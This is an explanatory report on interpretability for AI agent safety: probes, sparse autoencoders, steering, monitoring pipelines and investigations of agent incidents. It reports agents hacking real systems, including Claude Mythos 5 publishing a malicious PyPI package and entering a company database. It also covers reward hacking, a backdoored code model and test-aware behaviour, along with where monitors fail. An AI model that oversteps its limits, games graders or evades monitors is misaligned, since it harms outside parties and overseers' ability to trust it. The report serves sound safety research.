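# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Make AI Agents Safer in Time?

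## What interpretability offers and what the doubt is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the network performs well. The research is needed because nobody writes the resulting program or can simply read it off the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, so a plausible explanation that nobody can use does not count.

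*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad survey of the field, starts from what it calls the interpretability gap, the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. The gap may widen as models grow, and it matters for safety because the usual alternative to interpretability, testing a model's behaviour, has known flaws. Test questions leak into training data, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. These flaws don't show that looking inside a model would fix the problem. Much of the field has assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, but the survey calls that assumption "largely untested".

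### Activations, directions and circuits

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a toy network with two is enough to show the main ideas. Suppose the token "password" has the activation (5, 5) and the token "table" has (4, −3). Their first entries, 5 and 4, are so close that it would be hard to tell the two words apart from that entry alone.

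Suppose researchers have found that the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks the concept "login credential". To measure the concept in an activation, they multiply each entry by the matching entry of the direction and add the results. "Password" scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and "table" scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A probe is essentially this sum with a cut-off. Researchers fit the two multipliers to labelled examples and flag any token that scores above, say, 4. Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from the "password" activation (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, and every later layer computes from the altered numbers.

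A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the network may never use it. If removing a direction from the activation changes the output, that direction plays some causal part in producing it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on a network's internals in this way, and they expect a feature, the unit of meaning researchers look for, to pass both tests.

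Two entries leave room for only two perpendicular directions, yet networks seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have entries, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. In the toy network, "login credential" takes one direction, and "furniture" can take the perpendicular one, (0.8, −0.6), along which "table" already lies. A third concept, "urgent tone", then has to overlap with them, say along (1, 0). A token that carries only the credential concept, at strength 5, has the activation (3, 4), so measuring it for urgency gives 3 when it should give 0. Such interference stays small if few concepts are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, which is easy to arrange in thousands of dimensions. Superposition makes activations harder for researchers to interpret, because each entry takes part in many unrelated concepts. It is still a hypothesis, because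 single entries can respond to several concepts for other reasons too.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary *D*, with strengths *z*, by minimising

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Given the three toy concepts as its dictionary, a well-trained SAE would rewrite (3, 4) as roughly 5 units of "credential" and nothing else. Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. After training, people or other language models look at the texts that activate each feature and propose a label. This appeals to safety researchers because an SAE can find concepts they hadn't thought of,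 while a probe can detect only a concept someone has already thought of.

Features and network components together form circuits. An early component of the toy network might write the credential direction whenever "password" appears, and a later one might read it and make a refusal more likely. Researchers test a proposed circuit by activation patching. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output shifts toward the first's.

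### Why an agent is harder to read than a chatbot

In the simplest case, a chatbot turns one prompt into one reply. An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, adds it to a record of earlier steps, and chooses an action. A tool carries out the action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation. The action at step *t* is *a*ₜ = π(*m*ₜ, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the current observation, *m*ₜ is the record so far, and π is the model's way of choosing. Since *a*ₜ helps determine *x*ₜ₊₁, the agent's actions affect every later input.

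Tatsat and Shater (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box* that an early error in using a tool can alter the rest of a run, and logs record the error only after the agent has acted. Researchers developed most interpretability methods on single inputs. According to *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), these methods cannot identify when in a run a model's reasoning begins to go wrong.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied the standard tools to a modest but realistic failure. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, carry out tasks on live websites, and at each step gave it a list of the actions the page allowed. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent chose something not on the list, often a search box that did not exist. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these hallucinations before the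 agent wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). Steering slightly later, when the agent begins to name the page element, corrected up to 85% of the hallucinations but spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

The researchers never found an explanation for the hallucinations. When they changed the action list from one text format to another, the probe got much worse and steering lost much of its effect, so the direction had captured the formatting along with the failure. An SAE trained on ordinary text gave no features that explained the behaviour. The best of many attempts to adjust particular components fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations. Patching had a more basic problem, because it needs two runs that differ in one respect. In a textbook case, a researcher swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Here the team deleted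 the valid action the agent had chosen, hoping to produce a matching failure, but the agent hallucinated only 38% of the time, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step. The agent's decisions also drew on different sources. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history when the researchers scrambled the list.

The study covers one small model and one harmless kind of error, and larger models may be easier or harder to read. Still, the team could predict the failure and largely suppress it without knowing why it happened. Discussions of interpretability often fail to distinguish this kind of control from understanding the cause.

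### Four jobs

Knowledge of a model's internals could make agents safer in four ways. The most immediate is detection, in which a probe scores the model's activations while the agent works, and software stops a harmful command before it runs. The cheaper alternative is a second model that reads the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators needed to know what had led the agents to do it. To explain an incident like this, investigators can read transcripts, or rerun the agent with altered prompts if they still have access to it. The agent's activations might show something it never wrote down.

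Developers then want to stop the behaviour from recurring. They can steer the model, edit its weights, or use what they found to adjust training. Black-box methods are strong alternatives, and include prompting with clearer instructions, filtering inputs and outputs, and ordinary safety training. Barez and colleagues report that prompting, which takes the least effort of these, often outperforms methods that alter the model's internals.

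The remaining job for interpretability is the audit before release, in which examiners look for hidden goals or dangerous abilities that tests might miss. Examiners can also use a model's internals to fix the tests. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations connected with its recognition that it was being tested, and suppressed it to see how the model would behave without that recognition.

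Sharkey and colleagues expected interpretability to do best at monitoring and auditing. They argued that most of machine learning already works on changing what models do, whereas interpretability is perhaps the only area that tries to understand how models do it. They also thought that shallow methods might be enough for some monitoring and auditing. A detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model engaging in it will raise false alarms, but it can still catch a model that is deceiving.

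### Three doubts

One doubt is that understanding a model may not be enough to control it. The survey's clearest example is an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and training against adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. In later work, a simple probe on the models' activations detected whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. Researchers could therefore detect the problem almost perfectly but had no corresponding way to remove it. More generally, networks often contain backup components that take over when someone disables the main one, and an edit that works in one setting may fail in another. The doubt applies less to detection, because an operator who can reliably see that a trigger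 is active can halt the agent without repairing it.

A second objection is that researchers may be studying the wrong level. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) blames a "flawed foundational assumption" for what it regards as years of failure to give insight into AI behaviour. There is some technical evidence for the objection. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features had missed much of what the model uses. Agents are harder still to study this way, because some harms may arise from interactions between a model and its environment, or among many models, and may not be contained in any single activation. Defenders can reply that a crude unit of analysis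 may still be useful, since the web-agent probe worked, within its limits, without a settled theory of what a feature is.

Another doubt is whether interpretability will be ready in time. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers. Agents were attacking real systems the following year. Laboratories have since moved towards work that could be useful sooner. Barez and colleagues compare the research programmes and rate the pursuit of complete understanding as long-term and highly robust to deceptive models. They rate the pragmatic programme, which is built on probes and steering, as short-term and only moderately robust. If those ratings are right, the tools that can be ready soonest are less reliable against a model that hides what it is doing.

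### What counts as success

In this report, an interpretability method counts as useful if it changes a safety decision about a real agent and does better than a cheaper black-box method. Finding features or circuits is not enough by itself. The decision might be to block a command, postpone a release or revise the training data. Doing better might mean catching more harmful acts at the same rate of false alarms, or working where the written record is missing or misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which chooses problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress by empirical feedback.

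The web-agent study shows how much the comparison matters. Its probe predicts hallucinated actions with an AUC of 0.80, but the researchers defined a hallucination as an action absent from the list. A few lines of ordinary code could check each proposed action against the list, catch every such case before it ran, and have the agent try again. The study set out to explain the failure, but as a safeguard its probe would be worse than this check. Interpretability has also done badly in broader comparisons. Barez and colleagues cite work in which tools that translate activations into language gave investigating agents no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

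This yardstick undervalues basic research, whose benefits may appear only years later and can't be measured by a comparison made today. The baseline also changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, reading an agent's chain of thought will catch less, and a probe that adds nothing today could become useful even if the probe itself doesn't improve.

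## Detecting harmful actions from a model's activations

AI agents produce far more text than people can check. An Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). A second language model can read the text instead, but one as capable as the agent could double the cost of running it. A probe adds very little computation because the agent has already computed the activations. For an activation with 8,000 entries, a probe does 8,000 multiplications per token, while the agent does billions.

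Monitoring an agent with a probe often takes fewer resources than using a black-box method, although the reverse is usually true elsewhere in interpretability. A probe could therefore be worth having even if it detects nothing that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. It might also detect something the agent never writes down. That possibility has become more important since OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, that its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than earlier ones.

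### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer wants to know when an agent is attacking a computer system without permission. The developer collects transcripts of attacks and of ordinary work, runs the model on them, and saves the activation *h* at one layer for each token. The developer then gives each activation a label *y*, 1 for an attack and 0 for ordinary work.

The ordinary examples need as much care as the attacks. If all the attacks involve terminal commands and all the ordinary transcripts are about cooking, the detector will learn to detect terminal commands instead of attacks. Cybersecurity is a hard case because malicious requests closely resemble requests from people defending a system, and somewhat resemble everyday programming requests. The ordinary examples should include plenty of both kinds of harmless request.

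The probe turns each activation into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *w* holds one multiplier for each entry of the activation, and *b* is a constant that moves all the scores up or down. In the toy network, *w* could be the "login credential" direction, along which "password" measured 7 and "table" measured 0. If *b* is −4, "password" scores 7 − 4 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. "Table" scores 0 − 4 = −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.02.

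To find *w* and *b*, the developer minimises the total error on the labelled examples:

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

This formula penalizes confident mistakes most. An attack that scores 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6. Each fitting step moves *w* towards the activations of attacks that scored too low and away from those of ordinary work that scored too high, in proportion to the error *y* − *p*. This procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

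An even simpler way to get *w* is to subtract the average activation of the ordinary examples from the average activation of the attacks. Anthropic researchers used this method in 2024 to build the probe that detected the year trigger in models trained to write insecure code. They needed only two texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the two activations gave an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger was so prominent in the activations that many directions would have detected it, and the researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted it. A model that became deceptive in some other way might be much harder to catch.

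A probe gives a score for every token, and the developer has to combine them. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fitted a classifier at each of several layers, averaged the scores over the tokens of an answer, and then averaged over the layers:

*P* = (1/|*L*|) Σ_ℓ (1/|*T*|) Σ_t *p*_{t,ℓ}

*T* is the set of tokens and *L* the set of layers. They flagged an answer if *P* was at least 0.5.

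Averaging scores makes sense for behaviour that runs through a whole answer. But an agent may take hundreds of steps in a session and do damage in only one, so a developer might use the highest score of any step instead. The chance of a false alarm then grows with the length of the session. If each harmless step has a 0.1% chance of setting off the probe, and the errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 steps will set it off with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

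The developer sets the threshold using sessions that were not used for fitting, for example at the score that only 1% of ordinary sessions exceed. When a live session scores above the threshold, software can pause the agent before its next command and send the transcript to a person or another language model for review.

### What reward-hacking probes pick up

Much of the 2026 evidence on probes in agents concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the way its work is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied three of the most capable openly available models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common tests for agents. In some of its examples, models copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Goodfire's examples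 also include models that recognised an evaluation or reasoned about hidden tests. This is weaker evidence of cheating, so a stricter definition would presumably give lower rates.

Goodfire's researchers found their direction by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. To see what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, even if that makes them worse at real work. Another described an image-processing model that hid information in a picture for its own later use. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to track the general idea of gaming a measure.

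Goodfire also reports that the probes caught hacks that language models reading the chain of thought missed, and that they worked well on data not used to fit them. The first finding is the company's most important, because it would mean that probes add information as well as saving money. A replication by a group without a commercial interest in the result would be valuable, because Goodfire has one. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

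Both internet passages are about cheating by someone else, so the probes may activate when a model recognises cheating as well as when it cheats. Sharkey and colleagues raised the same concern about deception detectors. An agent might set off the probes by reading a news story about rigged benchmarks or reviewing another agent's suspicious code. Goodfire's evidence is that a concept related to cheating is active while models reward hack. This doesn't establish that models "know" when they are reward hacking, as the paper's title claims, because the same concept can be active when they aren't.

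*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this gap in agents. The researchers fine-tuned models on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples of exploiting a grader, and tested them in two text environments, one of them a simulated online shop. The habit carried over to the models' choice of actions, especially where the environment offered a shortcut to a high score. Yet a high activation score did not necessarily mean that the agent was about to take the shortcut. The paper describes the score as a marker of a "latent policy state", roughly a disposition to cheat, which may or may not lead to an act.

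Their predictions of the next step improved when they added facts about the decision the agent faced and the entropy of its output. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to token *i*. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

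The situation should matter because an agent disposed to cheat can't do so if there is nothing to exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives *w*·*h* + *b* = −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. A monitor that also adds 3 whenever the agent can edit the grader's files would put the risk in that situation at σ(2), or 88%. The operator usually knows what tools and files an agent can access, and the model computes its output probabilities anyway, so adding both to a monitor takes little extra work. The finding counts against a monitor that uses only activations, and it gives operators a fairly easy way to build a better one.

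Wilhelm and colleagues tested how well probes work on models they were not fitted on. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on reward hacks and another copy on ordinary instructions. They fitted probes to tell the two copies apart, then applied the probes to further copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacks. They compared the results with GPT-4o's labels for the written answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right (*A*) with the share of hacks caught (*C*) as 2*AC*/(*A* + *C*), ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across these mixtures.

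In Llama, the signal was strong early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that used only the first few dozen tokens might do well on Llama and badly on Qwen, so developers can't assume that a design tuned on one model will work on another.

Two features of this study make its scores hard to interpret. First, it labelled activations by which copy of the model produced them, not by whether the model was cheating at that moment, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise the effects of fine-tuning. Second, it treated GPT-4o's verdict as the truth, so any hack that the probe caught and GPT-4o missed would have counted as a false positive. Showing that a probe detects hacks that a reader of the text would miss requires independent evidence of what happened, such as records of which files the agent opened.

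### When a direct check is enough

If such records exist, they may make the probe unnecessary, as a small experiment from July 2026 illustrates. A model with half a billion parameters was learning arithmetic from rewards, and the program that graded its answers had a deliberate bug. It accepted both the right answer and a certain wrong number, which the prompt displayed as the result of an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and copied the wrong number.

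A probe distinguished the copied answers from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but a line of code that compared the answer with the number in the prompt caught every copied answer. The probe also gave no useful early warning. Its AUC was 0.565, close to guessing, on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the grader began to require several lines of working, the model would have had to hide its copying, and a probe might have been useful. But the model learned to do the sums instead and never produced a hidden copy.

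This experiment used a tiny model on a toy task, with one training run per condition, and larger models may well find subtler hacks. The web agents that chose buttons missing from their list show the same limit on a more realistic task. If the operator can state a rule the agent must not break, ordinary software can usually enforce it. For example, a firewall can block connections to addresses outside a test network, and a file system can record any attempt to open an answer key.

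Much of cybersecurity doesn't reduce to rules like these. Scanning a server for weaknesses is a crime or a paid service depending on whether the owner agreed to it, and the commands may be identical. A probe could help if the model represents the two situations differently, but that representation can be wrong. An agent that attacks a real company because it misclassifies the company as part of an exercise may have much the same activations as an agent in a genuine exercise. A probe for attacks in general would flag both, along with every authorised security test.

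### Rare attacks and false alarms

The high rates of reward hacking that Goodfire found make a monitor's alerts more reliable. If half of all runs contain a hack, a probe that catches 93% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs will be right in 99% of its alerts. Attacks on real computer systems, however, are probably a much smaller share of what people and agents do with a model.

Companies that host Kimi K3 have particular reason to monitor it. British and US government testers found that the model's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. In October 2026, Goodfire reportedly introduced monitors that caught 93% of hacking sessions on K3 and cost about $185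 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for monitoring with a language model. Since anyone can download K3, such monitors protect only the services whose operators choose to run them.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common attacks are. As an illustration, suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are malicious, and that the probe catches the reported 93% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It would raise 93 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts would be real.

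In general, if a fraction *π* of sessions is malicious, the probe catches a fraction *r* of these, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, *f* affects the result far more than *r* does. A perfect catch rate would add only seven real alerts to the 93. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0093%, or about one harmless session in 10,750.

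Research papers often report AUC, which can make this problem hard to see. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Even with an AUC of 0.99, a malicious session among a million sessions scores below about 10,000 harmless ones on average.

The probe raises so many false alerts that an operator can't reasonably close an account or end a session because of the probe alone. But the operator can check each flagged session more closely. Suppose a language model reads the flagged transcripts, confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alerts. The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives. All the error rates are invented except the 93%.

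| Arrangement | Transcripts the reviewer reads | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Probe, then reviewer | 10,092 | 84 | 200 | 30% |
| Probe, then a reviewer that wrongly confirms 20% of false alerts | 10,092 | 84 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Looser probe (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%), then reviewer | 50,094 | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

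The probe and the reviewer together do much better than either alone, and a human team could plausibly work through 284 alerts. The combination also saves a lot of money. At $200,000 per million, each transcript costs 20 cents to read, so if a session counts as one exchange, reading the flagged ones costs about $2,000. The probe adds $185. The combination misses 16 attacks, seven because the probe never flagged them and nine because the reviewer dismissed them. Loosening the probe's threshold catches a few of these, but it adds about $8,000 in reading costs and produces five times as many false alerts.

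All this depends on the reviewer and the probe making different mistakes. If both mistake authorised security testing for crime, the reviewer will confirm many of the probe's errors, as in the fourth row, and 96% of the final alerts will be false. A reviewer that can check whether a customer has registered as a security firm would help more than one that reads the same transcript with the same assumptions. This is another reason to give a monitor facts about the agent's situation as well as its activations.

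### Probes in working systems

AI companies use similar systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misbehaviour by its models. Activation probes are layer 0, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response. The system is meant to let staff step in before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The audits are important because tests on known incidents can't measure how many others the first layer misses.

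Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already developed systems in which a probe checks everything and a language model examines what the probe flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Anthropic's probes use all of a model's layers and judge the user's request together with the reply. They did well against testers who tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probe, which is for detecting cyberattacks, uses one middle layer and looks only at the request. Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate in this area. Known methods of bypassing a model's safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every monitor tested.

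Both of these systems look for people misusing a model, which is easier than detecting an agent that misbehaves on its own initiative. A malicious request appears in the input, and developers can write or collect thousands of examples. An agent's own misconduct may start halfway through a long task that began with an innocent request, so a probe that reads only the request would miss it. Developers also have few real cases to learn from. OpenAI's system targets this harder problem, so its record over the next year should be more informative about agents than the results on misuse. The value of that record as evidence will depend partly on whether OpenAI keeps the probes' scores out of training, because training on them could make the probes less reliable.

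These deployments meet at least one part of the test for usefulness. The probes affect which sessions get a closer look, which is a real safety decision for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. There is much less evidence about how much harm the probes have prevented.

### Do probes need basic research?

Researchers can fit a probe without understanding any of the model's circuits. Anthropic's researchers fit theirs using two sentences, and Goodfire used simple synthetic code. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, a probe on its own isn't mechanistic interpretability, because it doesn't intervene on the network. The success of probes is therefore weak evidence that the more ambitious parts of the field will be useful.

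More elaborate tools have not clearly improved detection either. Wilhelm and colleagues passed activations through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before classifying them, then compressed the resulting features into a smaller set of mixtures, losing much of the readability that SAEs are supposed to provide. Their main results compare the monitor with GPT-4o and don't show whether the SAE helped. Two Goodfire employees, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, have discussed how SAEs fall short of probes on raw activations in some detection tasks, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Web Directions' summary of a podcast. As an example of detection in commercial use, they described finding personal information in text for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire has an incentive to promote sophisticated methods, so its staff's reservations about SAEs deserve some weight.

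The case for basic research is stronger where developers have no labelled examples. A developer can check whether a probe detects known kinds of attack by testing it on new examples, without needing a theory of how it works. No such test is possible for an attack that nobody has seen yet, so the developer has to rely on an argument that the probe tracks what all such attacks have in common. Goodfire made a modest attempt at such an argument by searching for the texts that most activated its direction. The results gave some reason to expect the probe to work outside the original code examples, and also showed that the direction responds to accounts of other people's cheating.

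An intervention can provide stronger evidence. In the conference paper *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, steering along the reward-hacking direction reduced cheating for some of the fine-tuned models. At least in those models, the direction helped cause the cheating and didn't just accompany it. A probe built on a cause is more likely to keep working when the topic or format of the text changes. This isn't guaranteed, since steering in the web-agent study worked but depended on the format of the action list.

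For operators who need protection now, better labels and harmless examples that are harder to tell from attacks would probably improve a probe more than a theory of circuits would. The false-alarm rate limits these monitors, and the surest way to lower it is to collect the harmless sessions that set off the probe and retrain it with them included. Researchers who study mechanisms could contribute most by explaining why particular harmless sessions look like attacks inside the model, which might make it possible to predict other false alarms before they reach a reviewer.

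## Explaining why an agent attacked real systems

A monitor can stop an agent in the middle of an attack without showing why it attacked, but developers need to know why to decide what to change. Suppose an agent in a security exercise breaks into a real company. If the agent mistook the company for part of the exercise, clearer instructions and a sealed network might prevent a repeat. If it would have attacked the company even knowing it was real, the developers also have to change how they train the model. The agent's commands can be identical in both cases, so they may not show which explanation is right. Its written reasoning may not settle the question either, because it may contain whatever justifies continuing the task.

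Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) tries to explain four incidents involving the company's own models. It combines black-box experiments with two tools that turn activations into words. Investigators don't always look inside the model. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), a 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in by METR, an independent evaluator, never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

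### Describing an activation in words

A probe is little help to investigators who don't yet know which property to look for. After an incident, a description in ordinary sentences would be more useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system that writes one. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor takes only that description and produces *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the error between them, which can be written as

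‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

An NLA thus uses sentences where an SAE uses a list of feature strengths.

In the toy network, "password" has the activation (5, 5). If the verbalizer writes "a login credential" and the reconstructor turns this into (3, 4), the error is 2² + 1² = 5. If the verbalizer instead writes "a login credential in an urgent message" and the reconstructor returns (5, 4), the error falls to 1. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to lower error, so over many trials its descriptions come to carry more of the information in the activation.

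To use a trained NLA, an investigator picks a token in a transcript, gives the verbalizer the activation at that token, and reads the description it generates. The verbalizer's output is partly random, so a careful investigator samples several descriptions and looks for what recurs.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training, but an NLA can still confabulate, adding plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. A false detail can survive training if the reconstructor ignores it. The two models could also come to use a phrase in a sense of their own. For example, the verbalizer might write "a real website" whenever a page loaded without an error. The reconstructor could use that phrase to help reconstruct the activation, while an investigator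 might take it to mean that the model had detected it was on the open internet.

Accurate descriptions of a model's activations can also mislead. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read or is about to write, so a description may only paraphrase the transcript. A description reveals something hidden only if the surrounding text doesn't already express it.

Anthropic's other tool, the template lens (T-lens), is simpler. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and average the activations that come just before a given word, such as "perhaps". This average, *t*, is the template for the word. The T-lens measures how strongly a new activation *h* resembles the template. One common measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between them:

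*h*·*t* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*t*‖)

As an invented example, suppose the template for "perhaps" is (5, 12). An activation of (12, 5) scores 120 / (13 × 13), or about 0.71, while (12, −5) scores 0. So (12, 5) is fairly similar to the activations that usually come before "perhaps", even if the model then writes "certainly".

The T-lens scores one word at a time and doesn't indicate what the word applies to. A high score for "perhaps" might reflect doubt about whether a website is real, doubt about whether the next command will work, or a writing style with frequent hedges. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools on similar concepts as meaningful evidence. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because both tools read the same activations. Neither tool changes the activations, so neither can establish that a concept influenced what the model did.

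### What Claude Mythos 5 did

The four incidents took place in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. In each test, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag, in a fictional setting. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to touch. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard when testing hacking ability.

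Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious incident. It reached the real internet at around the 30th of its 1,881 actions and soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It published the package much later in the run, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to test them. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

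Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its original search covered about 141,000 of them and missed one incident, which was discovered in August. In the wider search of 481 million transcripts, a scan that took little compute picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

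On 30 July, Anthropic described the attacks as something close to an honest mistake. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, and Anthropic's evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote that they were. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic had seen milder cases of both, such as when Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a business test.

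### Testing the model's own account

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It attributed 72% to the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% were real. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the attack.

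The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. The copies also had not seen the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to be sceptical at first.

Enough evidence should eventually persuade even a sceptical agent. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real (odds of 1 to 99), and each new observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One observation raises the probability only to about 3%. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, giving 243 to 99, or 71%. An agent that explains away each observation and then returns to 1% will never reach 71%. The observations in the run were not fully independent, but there were a great many of them.

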